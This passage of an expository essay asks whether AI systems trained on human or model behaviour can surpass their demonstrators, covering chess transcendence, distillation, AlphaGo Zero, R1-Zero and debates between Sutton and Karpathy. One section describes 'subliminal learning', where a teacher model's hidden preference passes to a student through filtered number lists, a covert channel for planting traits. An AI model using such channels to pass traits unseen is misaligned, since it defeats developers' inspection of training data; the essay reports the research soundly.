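| After 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The unchanged model may have played badly after random moves because such moves resemble those of bad players. Changing its activations improved its play without adding any knowledge of chess, so it could evidently already play better than it did. A predictor can therefore be more capable than its behaviour suggests.

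### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can demand more intelligence than writing it did. Suppose a web page contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, with entries such as

8,633 = 89 × 97

The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that processes text from left to right gets the product, 8,633, first and has to find the factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover them from the product.

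Other texts pose the same problem in a less artificial form. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so a model would have to predict the experiment's outcome to predict the section fully. A model also has to predict on the spot, word by word, an essay that someone spent a week revising. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. Someone can slip up in a calculation without knowing how she went wrong, but a model has to account for the error to predict her exact answer. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses and performs her character's errors, but need not be as error-prone herself.

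These examples suggest that a model that predicts text as well as a person could still improve its predictions, so training on human writing does not limit a model to human ability. But training will not necessarily produce abilities beyond that level. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, will not learn to factor large numbers.

One reason is that training improves a model's average performance over an enormous amount of text. Suppose one word in ten million requires factoring a large number, and a model that can't do it gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. Learning to factor would reduce its average error by only

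log(10,000) / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.0000009

per word. A very slight improvement at predicting commas would be worth more. Some of the remaining error also comes from chance. If the gambler plays the right-hand machine 80% of the time, and nothing in the record reveals when she will switch, then the lowest average error that any predictor can reach is

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.50

per pull. More intelligence would not help.

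In replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, several readers accepted that the prediction task has no ceiling at human ability, but objected to the further claim that the task is harder than being a human. People also face tasks they could always do better, such as predicting what they are about to see. What a system achieves depends on its design and limits as well as its task. One reader added that the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were also training their models in other ways.

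A model that wrote what the writers it learned from would probably have written would reproduce their mistakes, even if it understood them better than they understood themselves. To surpass them, it has to produce something other than a faithful sample of their behaviour.

### Removing the demonstrators' mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, describe a simple way to do this. They use the word *transcendence* for cases where a model does better than the best of the people whose behaviour it learned to predict. They first prove that faithful imitation can't achieve this when every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation. If k chess players supply the data, a perfect predictor gives move y in position x the average of their probabilities:

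f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i would make that move. Choosing moves at random with these probabilities amounts to picking a player at random each time and making that player's move. If each move earns a score that depends on how good it is, the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

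Designers can change this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choices. In the usual method, a temperature of τ changes each probability according to

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/τ)

Suppose that in every position, players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of two possible errors 30% of the time:

| Temperature | Best move | Each error |
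|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

These players are wrong more often than they are right, but their errors vary enough that the best move is still the most common one. A model that always makes the most common move, as if the players had voted, is therefore always right. The same method would work with recordings of a single player if her errors varied in the same way.

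The method fails where players share a misconception. Suppose a fraction s of positions contain a trap, where players make one tempting error 50% of the time, find the best move 30% of the time, and make some other error 20% of the time. The model falls into every trap, so it finds the best move in 1 − s of all positions, compared with 0.4 − 0.1s for the players. It still finds the best move more often than they do if s is below two thirds, but a single trap can decide a game.

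Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent normally scores about 93% of the available points, so the network trained on the weakest players far surpassed them at this temperature, though it did not do so at a temperature of 1.

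The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. Averaging can remove careless errors, but it can't supply an understanding that all the players lack. In positions common enough to compare, the researchers found less variety in the moves when the data included stronger players. This fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from only three networks.

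The networks also often failed to choose the best move. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish considered best from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. A rating of 1500 is also modest, since most of the games in Karvonen's collection, also from Lichess, had players rated between 1550 and 1900. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

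### Combining what different people know

Shared misconceptions do less harm if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose 10 lawyers know the answer to a legal question, and 990 other people believe the same wrong answer. If each of them writes one comment, the right answer makes up 1% of the comments. If each lawyer writes 200 comments and everyone else still writes one, the right answer makes up 67%, and a model sampled at low temperature will give it. The same can happen with medicine or plumbing, so the model may know more than any one person.

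Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition for this. For a model to surpass two experts, a and b, without lowering the temperature, it must be true that

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where rₐ and r_b measure how good each expert's answers are on a topic, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the text about it. In other words, the expert who knows more about a topic must tend to write more about it.

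One experiment tested several ways a model could surpass experts, using a large collection of made-up facts about fictional people, places and other things. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about these subjects, wrote short paragraphs about them, and language models were trained on the paragraphs. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model at low temperature answered over 80% of questions correctly. When the experts instead specialised and wrote mostly about their specialities, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

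The hardest test required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know which company Ana works for, and another might know where the company is based, but neither could say where Ana's employer is based. The model's training data included 80,000 combined facts of this kind for which a single expert knew both parts. It got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a method that relied on shortcuts. When it could write down the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Such a model can therefore draw conclusions from other people's knowledge, but much less reliably than it can repeat what some of them know.

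In all these tests, the demonstrators supplied the answer or the pieces needed to work it out. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

An imitator can also beat an expert that is accurate but slow. Engineers sometimes use a program as the expert, such as one that plans delivery routes by exhaustive search. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an imitator can learn from solutions to small problems and then handle problems far too large for the expert. However, Gavenski and Rodrigues's imitators often failed on new mazes that were no larger than the ones they had trained on. An imitator can apply an expert's method to larger problems only if it has learned something close to that method.

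Some imitators surpass their experts by adding exploration. The method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards an agent both for behaving like the expert and for seeking out unfamiliar situations. The agent outperforms the demonstrations only on tasks where seeking novelty also tends to earn a high score. Because it has to learn from the results of its own actions, it is not trained only to predict others.

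Removing mistakes could in principle improve a learning method as well as a skill. Suppose a thousand gamblers try to follow the upper confidence bound rule, but each sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong. A network trained on their pulls and payouts might follow the rule more accurately than any of them. But lowering the temperature would spoil a method that relies on chance. A gambler might deliberately pick the less promising of two slot machines on a random 20% of her pulls, in case she has misjudged it. Her most common choice is always the more promising machine, so a network at a temperature close to zero would never pick the other one, and would lose the exploration along with the mistakes.

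### When one language model imitates another

A language model can also learn by predicting another model's answers, which developers call *distillation*. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models became better at following instructions and picked up ChatGPT's style and persona, but they improved little at getting facts right, writing code or solving problems. People hired to rate the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

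Style is easier to copy than knowledge because every answer shows the whole style but only a tiny part of the knowledge behind it. A model trained on thousands of confident explanations can learn to explain things confidently without learning much about subjects those explanations don't cover. The researchers concluded that companies could protect their lead by building more capable base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. They also expected that a group with an equally capable base model could easily copy a competitor's persona and behaviour.

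Later results show that distillation can pass on more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models had become much better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. One of these models did better than a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. Zhuang's four small models also improved at mathematics by training on one another's solutions, as long as the models checked the solutions first. A worked solution shows the steps to an answer, so a student can learn to take similar steps on other problems. The student also needs enough background to follow those steps, and newer base models have more of it.

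These students still learned from their teachers' good solutions, and one teacher, R1, had gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. On CL-bench, the test of learning from new material, the best student did not overtake its teacher. Distillation can spread an existing ability with little compute, even if it does not produce a new one.

Sometimes a student also picks up a trait that is nowhere to be seen in its teacher's text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in the following steps:

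1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, in 50 different ways and 100 times each.

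The student started out mentioning wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, it mentioned them in up to 50%.

The result depended heavily on the training method, which is called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. Instead of adjusting every weight, this method keeps each table of original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

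Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r determines how complicated it can be. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million weights in the full table. These are the results for wolves at different ranks:

| Rank of the correction | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mentioned wolves | 1% | 21% | 50% | 37% | 10% |

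When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the effect disappeared. A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference for wolves slightly changes which digits it produces, and at an intermediate rank, the easiest way for the student to match those digits is to become more like a model that prefers wolves. With more freedom to adjust its weights, the student can match the digits without changing its animal preference.

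The prompt also affected the result. The student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers had a short introduction in both training and testing that said it was a model called Qwen. When the introduction was left out of the test, the figure fell to 13%. When the introduction said the student was ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 98%.

Subliminal learning means that developers can't always tell what a student will learn by reading its training data. The effect is less promising as a way to acquire abilities from others. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models, so a machine presumably could not learn from people this way. Nief and colleagues found it unreliable even between copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether their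 own finding applies to those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service adjusts them.

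## Is learning from one's own actions needed as well?

Someone has to discover something before others can learn it by observation. R1, for example, had practised on problems with known answers before smaller models learned from its solutions. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think machines now have to discover far more for themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will come to learn mostly from *experience*, meaning data that an agent produces by acting and seeing what happens.

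### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton accept that a machine can become competent at many tasks by imitating people. But they think developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain the theorems nobody has proved yet. Artificial data produced by a fixed method helps only until the system outgrows it. Experience keeps providing new data because an agent gets into new situations as it improves.

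Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language, so that software can check every step. Although it started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, it then produced 100 million more by practising, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The source of the reward matters too. Suppose a system invents cake recipes, and an expert reads each one and rates it. The system can never discover a good cake that the expert wrongly expects to be horrible. It can if someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted. Both rewards come from people, but Silver and Sutton call only the second *grounded*, because it is based on experiencing the result.

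They also imagine training machines on human thought from different periods. A machine that learned from the people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these explanations by testing it against the world, so a machine that only learned their thoughts would be stuck with their mistakes. This is a good argument that somebody has to do experiments, but a weaker one that every learner has to, because most people who believe in quantum mechanics have only read about it.

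### Do animals imitate?

Sutton goes further in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. He thinks the basic processes are prediction and trial and error. A baby hears her mother speak, but nobody shows her which muscles to move. Sutton's former student Khurram Javed makes the same argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He says that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out.

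This is the correspondence problem again, and it does count against behavioural cloning as a theory of how animals learn, because cloning needs a record of the right action for each situation and animals hardly ever get one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy defends language models against Sutton but agrees with him here. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) says the closest case he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to help the child eat with a spoon, and he doubts that even this works like cloning.

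But animals can learn from others without a record of the right actions. The infant vervets copied their mothers' choice of corn, and the German children learned far more from demonstrations than the chimpanzees did. Heyes's theory allows for both Sutton's claim and these results, because she thinks children learn to imitate through ordinary association. For example, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent learned to copy the expert because copying earned rewards, without being told which action to take.

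Imitation may not be basic, but people may still owe most of their knowledge to it. Patel wanted to explain what sets people apart, since no other animal can make semiconductors. Sutton thought that what people share with animals mattered more, and said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel then raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work it all out alone. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. The Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks while remaining as intelligent as before, which suggests that Sutton is right about the ability to learn and Patel is right about what people do with it.

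### Does a predictor have a goal?

Sutton also objects that a language model has no goal. It learns what a person would say, and in his view nothing makes one answer better than another, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. An agent that seeks rewards can try something and find out whether it was right.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Patel replied that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts for one word. The two are close, but they aren't the same. Suppose a system earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the gambler's next pull. Its expected score is

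Σ p(a) · π(a)

where p(a) is the probability that she takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the system guesses it. If she plays the right-hand machine 80% of the time, guessing "right" 80% of the time earns 0.68 points per pull, and always guessing "right" earns 0.8. A reward for correct guesses would therefore teach the system to guess "right" every time, whereas cloning would teach it to match her 80%.

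More importantly, the system's guess changes neither her next pull nor the payouts, so the system never has to give up a point now to earn ten later. Patel also makes a more practical claim, that imitation can help a model learn afterwards from the real consequences of its own actions. This claim doesn't depend on treating the two as the same kind of learning.

### A substitute for evolution

Karpathy's main reply to Sutton is that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so of being born. It couldn't do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as a new reinforcement learning agent does. Evolution has already provided most of the ability. Engineers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a network on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gets the network to a point where it can usefully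 learn by reward.

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy recalls an early project at OpenAI in which agents tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They pressed keys more or less at random, almost never earned a reward, and so learned almost nothing. Developers now train such agents on top of language models.

An agent that learns only from rewards can get very little information from each attempt. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and finds out only whether it succeeded, each attempt gives it about 0.01 bits of information on average. A written solution of a few hundred words gives far more. Turing made much the same argument against teaching a machine by rewards alone. Sutton answers that an agent can also learn to predict what its actions will do, and that everything it sees and hears is useful for this, whether or not a reward follows.

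Patel questioned the comparison between pretraining and evolution. The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning, whereas pretraining seems to supply knowledge. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies both, because a network that learns to continue the patterns on the internet picks up facts and also develops the machinery for in-context learning. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the *cognitive core*. This is still a research proposal, but if the stripped model could still learn new tasks quickly, that would be good evidence that observation had taught it how to learn.

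Sutton remains suspicious of human data. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that make use of more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then add learning, but that in practice they had always become attached to the knowledge.

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton told investors at Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that learning from others is extremely important. Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining, only to keeping the weights fixed afterward. The two have an interest in the answer, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Their position is close to Byrnes's view of frozen networks, and it allows for a machine to learn a great deal by observation, provided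 that it keeps learning after that.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2023) argue that imitation and innovation are different abilities, and that language models can only imitate. Imitation passes on what people already know, while innovation requires a learner to look for the truth about the world, even when it contradicts what everybody says.

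They tested this with everyday objects. In the imitation task, people and models had to say which objects go together, such as a compass and a ruler. In the innovation task, they had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. The ruler belongs with the compass, but only the teapot would work. Psyche, in *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles than ChatGPT and other AI models*, gives the innovation scores, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* (2023) describes the comparison with imitation:

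| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Five models, worst to best | 59% to 83% | 8% to 76% |

Guessing among the three objects would score 33%. The worst model scored 8%, so it must have consistently picked the wrong object, presumably because rulers and compasses often appear together in text. This is the error one would expect from a system that relies on associations.

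The best model's result is harder to explain this way, because it was only nine percentage points behind the children. If learning from text made such choices impossible, no model should have come so close. The best model was also 68 points ahead of the worst, which suggests that the worst model's failure had at least as much to do with that model as with imitation in general.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment with 2026 models. They would very probably do better, given how much they have improved at harder reasoning, but a high score on the original questions would prove little, since the teapot example has been in newspapers and papers since 2023 and may be in their training data. A fair rerun would need new objects. It would also need tasks beyond choosing from a list, because Yiu claims that a child can evaluate and improve on conventional wisdom, and picking a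 teapot is a small part of that.

Gopnik later made a broader argument with a political scientist, a statistician and a sociologist. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, libraries and markets. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though a price involves no understanding. A language model likewise sums up what people have written, so someone who asks it for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), one of Gopnik's co-authors, adds that ideas always pass between minds in some outward form, such as speech or a demonstration, and that cultural technologies such as writing change how they pass.

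On this view, the comparison with a child is a mistake. People can use libraries because they can also perceive the world, form new ideas about it and test them, and a library can't do any of this however many books it holds. Farrell and colleagues conclude that making large models larger will not turn them into intelligent agents, though they allow that some other artificial system might become one. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026) and called the opposite view a category error.

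The comparison fits a model that only predicts text, but it fits less well once developers reward the model for running a program successfully or finding a proof that passes a check. Such a model has tried things and changed according to what worked, which no library does. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, but mainly the kind that still relies on people to judge the answers.

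### Go without human games

Researchers can test how much observation contributes by removing it, as Google DeepMind did with Go. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, had first learned to predict moves in human games and then practised against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played random moves at first.

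For each position, its network estimates v, the likely result of the game, and p, the probability of choosing each move. A search then looks ahead from that position and produces a better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

along with a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The second part is the cloning formula. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an imitator too, but its demonstrator is itself after a longer think. It can improve because the search finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, and because the final result shows whether they really were better.

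After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. This score exaggerates the benefit of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points, and a 600-point lead normally means winning about 97% of games.

Two other comparisons are fairer. The researchers trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, while remaining worse at predicting human moves. Another program, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. AlphaGo Zero clearly did not need human games, but they may not have been what held Master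 back, because Master also used some features that people had designed by hand.

Karpathy doesn't think we can conclude much about the rest of the world from Go, which he calls essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe. The program can calculate exactly what each move will do, every game has a winner, and a beginner that plays against itself wins half the time, so it gets useful rewards from the start. Nobody can practise medicine under these conditions. Sutton himself says that researchers have not yet built the agent he most wants to see, one that discovers for itself how the world works, at the right level of detail, and then plans with that knowledge.

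### Reasoning without worked examples

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a result that looked like AlphaGo Zero for mathematics. It had trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. The model received a reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required place. On a set of American competition problems, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its work.

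But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's V3 base model, which had already trained on almost 15 trillion fragments of text, including a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek skipped only the training on worked solutions that usually follows this pretraining.

The training method could hardly have worked otherwise. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets the score

A = (r − average r) / spread of r

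where r is the answer's reward and the spread is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose it writes 16 answers. If it solves such a problem 15% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one will be right. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, as a model that had read nothing would be lucky to do, the chance is 1 in 62,500.

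Even R1-Zero's habit of checking its work may have come from the text it was trained on. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the V3 base model already produced remarks about noticing a mistake and starting again. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on a few thousand worked examples. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek as a case of self-generated data replacing expert data. It better supports Karpathy's view, since the model learned from its own actions only after a very long period of observation.

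### New abilities or old ones?

If pretraining supplied so much, reinforcement learning might only have made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts.

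An invented example shows the pattern they found. There are 100 problems. The base model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 of them and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a correct answer on the first try. But it can no longer solve 20 problems that the base model could sometimes solve, and it solves no new ones. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. They concluded that the training methods of the time mostly narrowed a model's behaviour to solutions it could already produce, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ones. If they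 are right, observation extended these models' abilities more than experience did.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Rewarding one model built for mathematics at random improved its score on a standard test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. But other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

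Critics questioned the measure because a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning behind successes on hard problems, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) required the reasoning to be right as well as the answer, and the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

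Others trained for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA gave a small model over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, which is hard to explain if training only brings out existing abilities. (That original had itself learned from R1's solutions, so this was another case of practice after imitation.)

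The question also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof. A network that plays random moves would likewise eventually play a perfect game of Go, yet nobody thinks AlphaGo Zero merely brought out an ability that was there on the first day. The useful test is whether the base model could find the solution in a realistic number of attempts. It could for many of Yue and colleagues' problems, but apparently not for some of the puzzles in *ProRL*. So reinforcement learning can bring out existing abilities or add new ones, depending on how long it lasts and how far the tasks are from what the model already knows.

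### Games without instructions

These experiments used small models and familiar kinds of problem. The best current systems can also learn small games they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player into a series of unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation's September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra a score of 62.7% using the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games.

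Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different connecting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. So how well a system learns during a game depends a good deal on how it keeps track of what has happened, which fits the earlier arguments about notes and memory. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

Astra's score is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have shown them. It gives less support to the idea that observation is enough, because the player in these games learns by acting, without demonstrations. The games are also short compared with learning a trade, so they don't show whether a system with fixed weights could keep learning for months.

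In mathematics, models now produce results that were in nobody's training data. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that software can check, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. If even a fraction are correct, a system that began with human text has gone well beyond it. Sutton could accept this without changing his mind. He told Patel that mathematics is more like planning, because the rules are known, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. A model can't find out whether a drug works by computation alone.

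### Which kind of training deserves the credit?

Developers generally train leading models first to predict text, which is a form of learning by observation, and then to earn rewards, which is learning from experience. Either stage could therefore be credited with the results. An *ablation*, in which researchers remove one ingredient and train the system again, would help separate their effects, but the answer may depend on which ingredient they remove first.

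OpenAI's Minecraft model shows the difficulty. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its attempts after training on both videos and rewards, but neither kind of training got it that far alone. Measured from the video-trained model, rewards added about 80 percentage points. Measured from an untrained model, they added nothing. In general, the part that belongs to neither ingredient alone is

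S(both) − S(prediction only) − S(reward only) + S(neither)

where S is the score after each kind of training. For the pickaxe, this is nearly the whole 80 points, so asking which ingredient was responsible is like asking whether the length or the width of a field is responsible for its area. In Go, rewards were enough without any human games.

A test of general-purpose learning should measure how quickly a system picks up an unfamiliar kind of task, not how many tasks it can already do. Researchers could compare four versions of one network on this measure, giving each the same amount of computing. The version with only rewards would probably fail at anything involving language, for the same reason that Karpathy's early agents failed. That failure would show that learning from rewards needs a starting point, but not that the starting point has to be human behaviour. To test whether it does,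 researchers could give another version recordings of the physical world with no people in them.

A more revealing experiment would replace the laboratory notebooks, forum threads and other records of people finding things out in a model's training data with the same amount of polished text on the same subjects. If the retrained model learned new games more slowly than the original, even after identical training with rewards, then observing learners would have given the original part of its ability to learn. If it learned just as fast, that ability would more likely have come from the rewards or the variety of the text.

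Small studies already control pretraining in this way. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built artificial reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what their models had seen. Reinforcement learning added new abilities when the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. It helped models apply a skill in another setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. This would explain why Yue and colleagues and the *ProRL* team got different results, but the problems were much simpler than those that leading models solve.

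Repeating the experiment with a leading model would be very expensive. The internet also now contains a lot of text written by models trained with rewards, and a new model that only predicts this text still learns from the results of their practice. Even a version trained without rewards would therefore not show what human records alone can teach.
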